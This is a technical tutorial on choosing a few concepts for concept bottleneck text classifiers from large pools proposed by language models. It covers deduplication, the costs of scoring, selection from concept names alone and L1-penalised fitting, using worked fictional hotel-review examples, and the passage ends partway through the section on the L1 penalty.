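# Selecting a few concepts from hundreds of candidates proposed by a language model: sparse, greedy and submodular methods

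## The selection problem: candidates, scores and a small classifier

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores each input on a list of concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. The concepts are properties stated in plain language, such as "the review praises the staff", and designers often phrase them as yes/no questions. Because the prediction depends on the input only through these scores (the bottleneck), a reader can see which concepts influenced a given prediction, and can change a score to see whether the prediction changes.

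Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020 and relied on experts to write the concepts. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied it to text in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, with concepts such as food, ambiance and service for judging restaurant reviews. Language models can now write the concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT once per class and got 208 concepts for SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and 476 for DBpedia, whose texts fall into 14 topics. A task's candidate pool is the full set of concepts proposed for it, before any selection.

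A pool of that size is easy to produce but far too long to read as an explanation. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard approach as fixing the pool in advance, scoring the training data on every candidate, and keeping a small subset as inputs to a transparent model. The procedure that chooses this subset is called a selection rule, and the number of concepts it may keep, k, is the budget.

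### From a review to a prediction

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, use two restaurant reviews to show that concepts must distinguish texts with different labels. The first reviewer likes the food and the atmosphere but finds the menu limited, and gives three stars. The second likes everything, including the choice of dishes, and gives five. If the only concepts are "atmosphere" and "food quality", both reviews score +1 on each, and no classifier using only those scores can tell them apart. Adding "menu variety" lets a classifier separate them, because the first review scores −1 on it and the second scores +1.

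In their system, the language model GPT-4 answers a question about each concept for every review, such as "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?" A fixed rule turns each answer into a score of +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if the review is unclear or doesn't mention the concept. These scores form the score matrix, which has one row per review and one column per candidate concept, so selecting concepts means selecting columns.

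There is a cheaper way to fill it in. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Sun and colleagues score a text on a concept by the dot product of their embeddings, which is the same thing when both lists have length one. The saving is enormous. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts, so asking a language model about each of 476 concepts separately would take 266,560,000 calls. Embedding scores for their largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, while a language model needed 8.8 hours to label just 1,000 texts.

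The last part is the linear head, which gives each concept a weight for each class and adds up the weighted scores. If $x_j$ is an input's score on concept $j$, the total for class $c$ is

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_j W_{cj}\,x_j,$$

where $W_{cj}$ is the weight and $b_c$ a constant. The class with the highest total is the prediction. With only two classes a single total is enough, and logistic regression squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Each product $W_{cj}x_j$ is that concept's contribution to the class, so the explanation of a prediction is just a list of these products. A concept whose weight is zero for every class drops out of the model altogether.

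This approach gives up little accuracy on sentiment. With at most 30 concepts per dataset, Ludan and colleagues averaged 89.6% on three sentiment classification tasks, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. They tested on about 250 texts per dataset, so the gap is roughly one review per dataset. On six other tasks, including patent classification and fake-news detection, they averaged 74.5%, against 82.3% for GPT-3.5. Their explanation is that sentiment splits easily into separate judgements whose effects add up, whereas in fake news the meaning of one concept can depend on another, such as the date of the claim.

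### Why a small set

The first reason is that people have to read it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and used only six concepts to limit the mental load. People working alone got 76% right. With the model's label they got 81%, and with the label plus the six concepts 83%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the emails the model got wrong, people who could see the concepts but not change them scored 68%, against 55% for people who saw only the label. This is some evidence that a short explanation helps readers catch errors, but the study didn't test whether six concepts work better than a longer list.

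The best evidence on the effect of length itself comes from images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 125 people ticked which concepts were present in photographs and then guessed the model's prediction. They recognised 71.7% of the concepts actually in a picture when the list had 8 entries, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per picture rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds. Their success at guessing the prediction hardly changed (64.8% with 8 concepts, 63.6% with 32), so the drawback of longer lists was the extra time and attention they took. When participants chose between explanation lengths, with the accuracy of each shown, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% picked 64.

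The second reason is money. When a language model does the scoring, the number of calls for each new text is proportional to the number of concepts, as Ludan and colleagues point out. At one call per concept, classifying a review takes ten calls with ten concepts and 476 calls with 476. This argument depends entirely on how the scores are produced. Sun and colleagues train a network layer to reproduce the embedding scores, so their classifier makes no language-model calls on new texts, and an extra concept costs almost nothing to run.

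The third reason is that a large set lets the classifier use information in the scores beyond what the concepts' names describe. Feng and colleagues give an example from bird pictures. A person asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a grey breast answers no, which is scored 0. A model producing continuous scores might give 0.2, because the breast is blue or because the head is grey. The linear head can use that 0.2 as a hint about the species, even though it has nothing to do with grey breasts. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it for a single concept, whose score leaks when it carries more information about the label than the concept's true value does. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it for a whole model, as any accuracy beyond what the best possible classifier could reach from the true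 concept values.

One faint hint does little harm, but a head with several hundred columns can add up several hundred of them, and its predictions may then be accurate while depending little on what the concepts mean. Keeping few concepts limits this leakage but doesn't rule it out, since even ten continuous scores can carry more information than ten yes/no answers. Sun and colleagues note that work on image models introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts a model uses to predict each class, partly to control leakage.

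### Choosing at most k columns

The selection problem can now be put exactly. Let $X$ be the score matrix, with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, and let $y_i$ be the label of input $i$. For a set $S$ of columns, write $X_{i,S}$ for the part of row $i$ that lies in those columns. The task is

$$\min_{S,\;W,\;b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i,\;W X_{i,S}+b\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|\le k,$$

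where $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In words: find at most k columns such that the best linear head on those columns fits the labels as well as possible. Statisticians know this as best subset selection, and they were working on it long before anybody had a language model to propose the columns.

For any one set of columns, fitting the head is routine. The trouble is the number of sets. With 500 candidates and a budget of 10 there are

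$$\binom{500}{10}=\frac{500\times 499\times\cdots\times 491}{10\times 9\times\cdots\times 1}\approx 2.5\times 10^{20}$$

subsets of exactly ten concepts. A computer that could fit and check a million of them every second would need nearly eight million years. Nor is there a known shortcut that always works. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

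Exact answers can still be possible in practice. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) reports that the exact routines in popular statistics packages could handle only around 30 variables. Mixed-integer optimisation, which rules out whole families of subsets without fitting each one, solved problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of rows in minutes and proved the answers optimal. A pool of 500 concepts is about that size. Those results are for ordinary regression, however, and the subset that fits the training data best does not always predict best on new data. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) note that coarser searches can overfit less. They describe greedy methods, which add or remove one variable at a time and never revisit a decision, as particularly fast and robust. There are therefore good reasons to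 use an approximate method even when an exact one is feasible.

The formal problem is only to find a good fit within a budget, but anyone comparing selection rules needs to track three outcomes. Accuracy is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets right. Explanation length is the number of concepts a reader must take in to understand a prediction. Redundancy is overlap among the chosen concepts, either in their wording or in the inputs on which they score high.

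Redundancy is easy to neglect because a model with redundant concepts can still be accurate. Ludan and colleagues tried to prevent it by showing the language model the concepts it had already produced, and by accepting a new concept only if it improved the classifier by a set margin on a sample of training texts. Three of the researchers then reviewed the accepted concepts for six datasets and still judged 25% of them redundant. Each redundant concept took up a place in the explanation and required a language model call for every text.

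### A worked example: four concepts for hotel reviews

Two measures are enough to show how redundancy makes a selection worse. The first is the correlation between two concepts' scores across the reviews, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores rise and fall together along a straight line. The second is the cosine between the concepts' embeddings, which compares their wording. Guyon and Elisseeff note that correlation is also a cosine, calculated after subtracting each concept's average score from its scores.

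The other measure, R², is the share of the label's variance that a linear fit explains, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. An R² of 0 means the fit does no better than always guessing the average label, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every label exactly. For a single concept, R² is the square of its correlation with the label. The same formula works for two classes coded as −1 and +1. R² measures fit rather than accuracy, and one can calculate it by hand.

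This example and its numbers are fictional. A language model has proposed four concepts for predicting guest satisfaction from hotel reviews, and we can select at most two.

| Concept | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| A: says the staff were friendly | 0.60 |
| B: praises the service | 0.58 |
| C: reports a clean room | 0.45 |
| D: mentions breakfast | 0.10 |

The simplest selection rule is to rank the concepts by their correlation with the label and keep the top two. That gives A and B. But a review that calls the staff friendly nearly always praises the service too, and the scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.90. For two concepts whose correlations with the label are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and whose correlation with each other is $r_{12}$,

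$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2\,r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}.$$

For A and B this is (0.36 + 0.3364 − 0.6264) / 0.19, or 0.368. For A and C, whose scores have a correlation of only 0.20, it is (0.36 + 0.2025 − 0.108) / 0.96, or 0.473. With just four candidates there are only six pairs, so here exhaustive search is easy:

| Pair | Score correlation | Embedding cosine | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.473 |
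| B and C | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.453 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.35 | 0.370 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.368 |
| B and D | 0 | 0.35 | 0.346 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.213 |

The pair chosen by ranking comes fourth out of six. It scores slightly lower than A and D, although breakfast is almost unrelated to satisfaction. All four concepts together reach only 0.489, so adding the other two to A and C gains little.

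To see why, rearrange the formula to show what the second concept adds once the first is in place:

$$R^2-r_1^2=\frac{(r_2-r_1r_{12})^2}{1-r_{12}^2}.$$

The product $r_1r_{12}$ is the correlation the second concept would have with satisfaction if it were related to satisfaction only through the first. For B this is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, close to its actual correlation of 0.58, so adding B raises $R^2$ by only 0.008. For C the product is 0.12 and the actual correlation is 0.45, so the gain is 0.113. Ranking fails here because A and B overlap. If their scores had a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.90, the pair would have an $R^2$ of 0.580 and ranking would have found the best choice.

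Guyon and Elisseeff warn that ranking variables one at a time tends to pick a redundant subset. They also point out that correlated variables aren't always redundant, since averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing cancels some of the noise, and that a variable that is useless by itself can help when combined with others. In the last formula, for example, a concept with $r_2=0$ still brings a gain if its scores are correlated with those of a useful concept. A rule that discards every weak candidate at the start would miss such a concept. Guyon and Elisseeff still recommend ranking as a baseline, because it needs only one number per variable and a sort, and it isn't prone to overfitting.

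The embedding cosines in the table depend only on the wording of the concepts. For A and B the cosine is 0.92, so a check for near-duplicates in the pool could have caught this pair before scoring. For C and D it is 0.50, the second highest of the six, because clean rooms and breakfast are both things people mention about hotels, but their scores in these reviews are uncorrelated.

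## Preparing the pool: removing duplicates and scoring what remains

Removing near-duplicates usually comes before scoring, because each one removed is one less column of the score matrix to pay for.

### Removing near-duplicates

The usual procedure is short:

1. Compute an embedding for every concept in the pool.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, so that the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity.
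3. Keep the first concept on the list.
4. Compare the next concept with every concept kept so far. If any of the cosines is above a threshold, drop the new concept. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat step 4 to the end of the list.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, follow this procedure for an image classifier that spreads its concepts over a decision tree. They set the threshold at 0.9 in all their experiments, and when two concepts are too similar, they keep the earlier one. Their embeddings come from CLIP, a model that places images and short texts in the same space.

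In the fictional hotel pool, "says the staff were friendly" (A) and "praises the service" (B) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and no other pair is above 0.50. With a threshold of 0.90, the procedure drops B and keeps A, C (the clean room) and D (breakfast). Ranking these three then picks A and C, the best pair. With a threshold of 0.95, all four concepts stay, and ranking picks A and B again.

So the threshold matters, but there isn't much theory behind the popular value of 0.9. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also use it in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, and say they chose their cut-offs mainly by trial and error, looking for the most useful explanations. Several later image papers reuse it: *CEIR* (2023), *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the last with embeddings from a model trained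 on medical images. For text, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use 0.8 in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different embedding models, because some crowd all short texts together and others spread them out. For a new pool, it is worth reading the twenty or so pairs just above and just below the threshold before trusting it.

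Bigger pools contain proportionally more duplicates. Oda and colleagues group a large text collection into clusters and have a language model write ten yes/no questions for each cluster. With 40 clusters, filtering left 213 of 400 questions, or 53%. With 4,996 clusters, it left 13,914 of nearly 50,000, or 28%. For images, a duplicate filter used by Oikarinen and colleagues cut the final concept set by 6% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and by 33% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

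A laptop can compare all 179,700 pairs in a pool of 600 concepts in well under a second. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size, and *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a collection too large for comparing every pair. Instead, it finds the 64 nearest concepts to each concept and applies the threshold only to those.

### Which duplicate survives

If B came before A in the hotel list, the procedure would keep B and drop A. Ranking would then pick B and C, with an R² of 0.453 instead of 0.473. The loss is small, but it depends only on which concept the language model listed first.

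The order of the list can also change how many concepts remain. Suppose we add a fifth concept, E, "says the service was quick", whose cosine is 0.91 with B and 0.80 with A. If the list runs A, B, E, then A removes B, and E remains because it is not close enough to A. If the list runs B, A, E, then B removes both A and E.

The obvious remedy is to sort the list by quality first, as Oda and colleagues do. They take five texts from the cluster that a question should describe and five from other clusters, and ask a language model the question about each text. The question's quality is the share of yes answers in the first group minus the share in the second. A question with four yes answers out of five in its own cluster and one out of five elsewhere gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When two questions are too similar, they keep the one with the higher quality. The same method can be used for classification,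 with classes in place of clusters, and requires ten answers per candidate.

Another way to remove the dependence on order is to cluster similar concepts and keep one representative of each group, for example the concept with the highest average cosine to the others. The result depends on how groups are defined. If one link above 0.90 is enough to join a group, A, B and E end up together, and B represents them as the most central. In a large pool, however, such links can form long chains whose ends have little in common. If every pair within a group must be above 0.90, A and B form one group and E stands alone. If B then represents the first group, the cleaned pool contains both B and E, whose cosine is 0.91. The one-pass procedure avoids both problems and is hard to improve on here, because every concept it drops is close to one it keeps, and no two concepts it keeps have a cosine above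 the threshold.

### When wording misleads

Embedding similarity can flag different concepts as duplicates and fail to flag concepts that are worded differently but apply to the same texts.

Opposites are the main danger in the first direction. "The staff were friendly" and "the staff were rude" share a subject and most of their words, and people use them in the same kinds of sentence. Embedding models learn from such patterns of use, so they often place opposites, or a statement and its negation, close together. The film-review concepts of Sun and colleagues, for example, include both "clever and unexpected humor" and "lack of humor or wit". Their model learned its concept scores from embedding similarities, and one of the sentences it scores highest for clever humour criticises a film's humour, mocking the film for assuming that elbows in the face are inherently funny.

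A filter can also merge specific concepts into a vaguer one. On CIFAR-10, Oikarinen and colleagues' filter sensibly removed "4 wheels" because the pool had "four wheels", and "the ocean" because it had "the sea". But it also removed both "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" as duplicates of "a large body". The first fits a truck and the second a horse, which are both CIFAR-10 classes, but "a large body" fits either.

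Conversely, "mentions snow" and "mentions the ski lifts" have different meanings but may apply to nearly the same reviews of a mountain hotel, in which case a classifier gains almost nothing from having both.

The scores themselves can reveal both kinds of error. The alternative to comparing wording is to compute the correlation between two columns of the score matrix and drop one of the concepts if it is too high. Here are three pairs with fictional numbers, in which a language model has answered yes or no for each review:

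| Pair | Embedding cosine | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly staff, praises the service | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Friendly staff, rude staff | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| Snow, ski lifts | 0.60 | 0.95 |

A cosine threshold of 0.90 removes one concept from each of the first two pairs and keeps both concepts in the third. A correlation threshold of 0.85 removes one from each of the first and third pairs and keeps both in the second, which is what we want.

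The −0.41 comes from a set of 100 reviews, of which 40 describe the staff as friendly, 20 describe them as rude and 40 don't mention them. A classifier with only the first concept cannot distinguish the reviews that describe rude staff from those that don't mention staff. If every review described the staff as either friendly or rude, the correlation would be −1 and the second concept would be redundant, because the linear head could give the first a negative weight. The comparison should therefore ignore the sign of the correlation.

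Score correlation also has weaknesses. It can be computed only after scoring, so it can't avoid most of the scoring work unless a small sample of texts is enough. It also depends on the collection of texts. Snow and ski lifts may be strongly correlated in January reviews but less so in a set that includes hotels in Norwegian cities. Finally, it is unreliable for rare concepts. If two concepts each apply to only two reviews out of 500, and they are the same two reviews, the correlation is exactly 1.

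A less obvious problem arises when the scores are themselves embedding similarities. Let $u$ and $v$ be the embeddings of two concepts and $x$ the embedding of a text, all of length one. Then

$$|u\cdot x-v\cdot x|\;\le\;\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}.$$

The closer two concepts are in the embedding space, the more alike their columns of scores must be. If their cosine is 0.98, their scores can't differ by more than 0.2 on any text. So if the embedding model places "friendly" and "rude" too close together, the correlation between their scores will tend to be too high as well. Detecting this mistake requires scores from another source, such as a language model's answers.

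It makes sense to remove plain paraphrases with a strict cosine threshold before scoring, and to deal with concepts that apply to the same texts afterwards. Some selection rules already handle this overlap, because they count only what a concept adds to those already chosen.

### Concepts that restate the label

A concept such as "the guest enjoyed the stay" would correlate very highly with satisfaction, so every selection rule that uses the label would pick it early. The resulting explanation would be circular, because the concept restates the label. Such concepts have to be removed before selection.

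Wang and Paschke delete any concept that contains a class name, ignoring capitals. Oikarinen and colleagues delete any concept whose cosine similarity with a class name is above 0.85. On CIFAR-10, the cosine filter removed ten of 174 concepts, including "a cat", "cars" and "vehicle". It also removed "truck driver", which is evidence for a truck rather than another name for one, and "animal", which was too close to "dog" even though six of the ten classes are animals.

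The paper's figure of the unfiltered model shows why filtering is worthwhile. The concepts with the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters on, the largest weights were for four wheels and a steering wheel.

Both methods make mistakes on text. AG News is a collection of news items in four classes: world, sports, business and technology. One of Sun and colleagues' concepts for it, "sports events and achievements", is close to being the label, and a text search for "sports" would find it. But a search for "world" would also delete "describes a World Cup match", a useful sign of sports news. In sentiment tasks the class names are "positive" and "negative", so a search for them would miss "the guest enjoyed the stay". The cosine between that sentence and the word "positive" may not be high either. It is better to compare each concept with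 a few full sentences that state the label in different ways, and a person should still read the concepts with the highest correlations.

*CEIR*, by contrast, keeps class-related concepts and tags them with the class. That can be reasonable when the aim is a good representation of images, but it defeats the purpose of explaining why an input belongs to a class.

Filtering hardly affects accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues switched off their five filters one at a time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.26% with all of them on and 86.74% without the class-name filter, the largest change. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed within 0.04 points of 71.89% except when they removed the duplicate filter. That left so many concepts that the training method couldn't reach the intended sparsity, and accuracy fell to 70.90%. The reasons to filter are therefore readability and computing time, which are also the reasons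 Oikarinen and colleagues give.

### What the score matrix costs

Take 5,000 texts and 600 candidates. With one language-model answer for each combination, the score matrix needs

$$5{,}000\times 600=3{,}000{,}000$$

answers. If removing duplicates takes out a third of the pool, as it did on ImageNet, 400 candidates are left and the number falls to 2,000,000. For a sense of the time involved, the 8.8 hours that Sun and colleagues needed to label 1,000 DBpedia texts on 476 concepts works out at about 15 answers a second. At that speed the full matrix takes 55 hours and the reduced one 37. Deduplication saves 18 hours in exchange for 600 embeddings.

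Even with a separate question for each cell, some of the computation can be avoided. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* that the model can reuse stored intermediate results from one question to the next, and that a yes/no answer is only one token long (a token is a word or piece of a word). That still leaves three million questions, and the remaining options all reduce that number.

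**Embedding similarity with a correction.** Embedding scores need only 5,000 text embeddings and 600 concept embeddings. Sun and colleagues found these scores too rough and corrected them using the true labels. ChatGPT had proposed each concept for a particular class, so they could write

$$\tilde x_{ij}=\begin{cases}x_{ij} & \text{if } x_{ij}>0 \text{ and concept } j \text{ belongs to class } y_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

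where $x_{ij}$ is the original score of text $i$ on concept $j$ and $y_i$ is the text's label. The correction needs the label, which new texts lack, so Sun and colleagues apply it only to the training scores that their network learns to reproduce.

The correction raised accuracy on all four of their datasets, with the small language model RoBERTa as the base:

| Scores | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
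|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Embedding similarity, corrected | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Language-model answers | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| No concepts (RoBERTa, fine-tuned) | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

Without the correction, embedding scores did worse than language-model answers on three of the four datasets, but with GPT-2 as the base they did better on all four. Neither comparison is quite even, because Sun and colleagues could afford language-model answers for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

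The corrected scores are misleading for selection because the correction uses the label. A concept proposed for positive reviews now scores 0 on every negative review, whatever the review says. If ChatGPT had proposed "mentions breakfast" for the positive class, that concept would look like one of the best in the pool. A positive review that complains about the price would score 0 for "overpriced". The correction makes every column related to the label, even if the concept itself is not, so anyone selecting concepts should use the uncorrected scores.

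The finished network's scores still carry some of their intended meaning. People rated how well each concept matched the texts that scored highest on it, and gave Sun and colleagues' model an average of 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for the model built on language-model answers. The raters saw only the top few texts, so they could not catch scores wrongly set to zero. Deleting the concept "overpriced" from the restaurant model was a better test. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of those reviews called the place overpriced.

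**One model can answer all the questions.** Benara and colleagues use answers to 674 yes/no questions to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. To avoid making 674 calls to a large language model for each snippet of text, they trained RoBERTa to imitate the larger model's answers, with one output per question. RoBERTa answers all the questions in one pass. On new snippets, its answers matched the larger model's 88.5% of the time. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell from 0.114 to 0.111, or to 0.113 when they used RoBERTa's probabilities instead of yes/no answers.

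That is a large saving for anyone with millions of texts, but 88.5% agreement is hard to judge without knowing how often the answer is yes. If it is yes 10% of the time, a model that always answers no will agree 90% of the time. Benara and colleagues also note that individual errors matter less in their work because each prediction combines many questions and snippets. Errors would matter more in a review classifier with ten concepts, which has much less to average over.

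The training answers also take computation to produce. Benara and colleagues used about 154,000 snippets for training and validation, with 674 answers each. That is 104 million answers, far more than the three million we were trying to avoid. Oda and colleagues used far fewer answers. They started from an ordinary text embedding and fitted one small regression model per question, using a language model's answers on only 100 texts: 50 from the question's own cluster, 30 from similar clusters and 20 from elsewhere. For 600 candidates, that is 60,000 answers, or 2% of the full matrix.

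Selecting concepts takes fewer examples than training the final classifier, so Wang and Paschke select on a class-balanced sample of up to about 15,000 images, with around 30 or more per class. In the running example, we could score all 600 candidates on 500 texts (300,000 answers), select ten, and score only those ten on the other 4,500 texts (45,000 answers). The total is 345,000 answers, nearly 90% fewer than the 3,000,000 needed to score every candidate on every text.

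Scoring concepts on a smaller sample makes the scores noisier. If a concept has no relation to the label, its correlation measured on $n$ texts is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ away from zero, which is 0.045 for 500 texts and 0.014 for 5,000. Among 600 such candidates, the largest correlation will typically be a little over three times as far from zero, around 0.15 for 500 texts and 0.05 for 5,000. The breakfast concept, with its true correlation of 0.10, would therefore be indistinguishable from a useless concept with a high score by chance in the small sample, but would stand out in the full set. The problem is worst for rare concepts, because one that applies to 1% of reviews appears in only about five of 500.

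### Choosing from names alone

The most drastic saving is to skip the scores and ask a language model which concepts look useful. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, tested this on tables of data, where the candidates are columns such as "blood pressure" and the target is an outcome such as heart failure. They tried three variants:

- **Score:** the model rates each candidate from 0 to 1, seeing only its name and the target, and the highest ratings win.
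- **Rank:** the model sees all the names at once and puts them in order.
- **Sequential:** the model adds one candidate at a time, and after each step it learns how well a classifier built on the current set performs.

The first two never use the data. The third does, indirectly, through the performance figures.

Jeong and colleagues measured each method by the AUROC of a logistic regression trained on the chosen columns. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They varied the share of columns kept from 10% to 100% and summarised the results as an area, roughly the average AUROC over all budgets. These are the means of their figures over seven classification datasets:

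| Method | Mean area |
|---|---|
| Forward selection | 0.823 |
| GPT-4, rank | 0.821 |
| GPT-4, sequential | 0.818 |
| L1-penalised fitting | 0.817 |
| GPT-4, score | 0.816 |
| Random choice | 0.731 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the two standard methods that learn from the data, forward selection and L1-penalised fitting. The differences among the top five are tiny, partly because the area includes large budgets, where every method keeps nearly everything. Memorisation doesn't explain the result, since GPT-4's ranking beat all the data-driven methods on a dataset about YouTube channels published after its training data ended. Model size did matter, as the score variant with the smallest model, Llama-2 7B, averaged only 0.763.

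Names were less reliable in some of the seven regression tasks. For predicting the progression of diabetes, GPT-4's ranking gave an average error of 49.0, hardly better than the 50.2 from random choice, while forward selection gave 44.6. The sequential variant, which uses feedback from the data, gave 45.3. Jeong and colleagues warn that the approach can fail when the relationships in a dataset differ from what the names suggest.

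Results will probably be weaker on a pool of generated concepts. A data table contains columns recorded for other purposes, many of them obviously irrelevant to the outcome. But a language model proposed every concept in the pool because it sounded relevant, so asking a similar model to rate relevance adds less. Rating names one at a time also doesn't remove redundancy, since "friendly staff" and "good service" would both get high ratings. And a concept's name doesn't indicate whether the concept can be scored accurately.

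Still, the price is hard to beat, and rating names makes a good first cut. One call per candidate is 600 calls, which might reduce the pool to 200 before any text gets a score. The costs for 5,000 texts and 600 candidates, with ten concepts in the final model, compare as follows:

| Approach | Language-model answers |
|---|---|
| Every candidate on every text | 3,000,000 |
| The same after removing 200 duplicates | 2,000,000 |
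| One shared model, trained on answers for 1,000 texts | 600,000 |
| All candidates on 500 texts, then ten on the rest | 345,000 |
| One small model per candidate, 100 texts each | 60,000 |
| Rate the names, then score ten on every text | 50,600 |
| Embedding similarity | 0 |

The figure of 1,000 texts for the shared model is a guess at what would work, and a harder task could need many more. Removing duplicates first would reduce the computation needed for every approach in the table that starts from all 600 candidates and uses a language model.

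### Concepts that are easy to score

Every selection rule that uses scores sees a concept only through them. If the scores are wrong part of the time, the concept looks less useful than it is. Suppose a yes/no concept applies to half of all reviews, and the scorer gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, regardless of the review's label. Then

$$r_{\text{measured}}=(1-2e)\,r_{\text{true}}.$$

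In a fictional example, the concept "Suggests that the staff went out of their way" has a true correlation of 0.60 with satisfaction. Scoring it requires judgement, and the scorer is right only 88.5% of the time, which lowers the measured correlation to 0.77 × 0.60 = 0.46. "Mentions a free upgrade" has a true correlation of 0.50, and the scorer almost never misses it, so its measured correlation stays close to 0.50. It therefore ranks first, even though its true correlation is lower.

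This is the right choice for accuracy, because the classifier will have to use the same imperfect scores on new texts, and the upgrade predicts better with those scores. But it makes the explanation misleading, because a reader of the finished model would conclude that guests care more about upgrades than about effort, when the difference is in how easily a model can spot each one.

Filters can introduce the same bias before selection begins. Oikarinen and colleagues remove concepts that CLIP does not find in the training images. On CIFAR-10, this deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the dataset has many horses, deer and dogs. A later filter, which removes concepts that their network cannot learn to score, deleted "a wheel". Legs and wheels are plainly visible in the pictures, so CLIP probably struggles to recognise them in such small images. Oikarinen and colleagues report that CLIP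 responds weakly to CIFAR's low-resolution images. The equivalent filter for text drops concepts with hardly any yes answers, so it could also remove concepts that reviewers imply without stating.

Errors can also make a concept look better than it is if they depend on the label. For example, a language model reading an enthusiastic review may answer that the room was clean when the review never mentions the room. The formula above doesn't apply to such mistakes, which raise the concept's measured correlation with the label.

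The practical defence is to check the answers by hand. Checking all 600 concepts would take too long, but a reviewer can check the twenty or thirty nearest the cutoff by reading 50 texts for each, half of which the model answered yes, and counting the mistakes separately for each class. If the error rates are similar across classes, the concept is probably better than it looks, and a clearer question or a stronger model may raise its score enough for it to be selected. If the mistakes mostly agree with the label, the concept's high correlation is partly an artefact, and it should be replaced by a concept whose scores aren't inflated this way.

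## Selecting by penalised fitting: L1 and elastic net

Penalised fitting replaces the search through subsets with a single fit of the linear head to the whole score matrix, adding a penalty for the size of the weights. With the right kind of penalty, most weights become exactly zero, and the concepts with non-zero weights are the selection.

### The L1 penalty

For a numerical label, such as a satisfaction score, the fit solves

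$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-b-\sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ is the price of one unit of weight. Statisticians call this method the lasso. For two classes coded −1 and +1, logistic regression replaces the squared error:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i(b+\sum_j w_j x_{ij})}\Big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

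Both problems are convex, so an algorithm that steadily lowers the objective cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Fitting either model with a few hundred concepts and a few thousand texts usually takes seconds.

The L1 penalty per unit of weight is the same for every concept, so the scale of the scores matters. A yes/no concept that applies to half of all reviews has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that applies to 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.1. To have the same effect on the spread of the predictions, the rare concept needs five times the weight and so incurs five times the penalty. Practitioners therefore usually standardise each column first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The drawback is that this removes the disadvantage for rare concepts, whose correlations are the least reliable.

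### Why weights reach exactly zero

Take a single concept whose correlation with the label is $r$, with both standardised. The quantity to minimise is then $\tfrac12(1-2rw+w^2)+\lambda|w|$, and the best weight is

$$w=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\max(|r|-\lambda,\;0).$$

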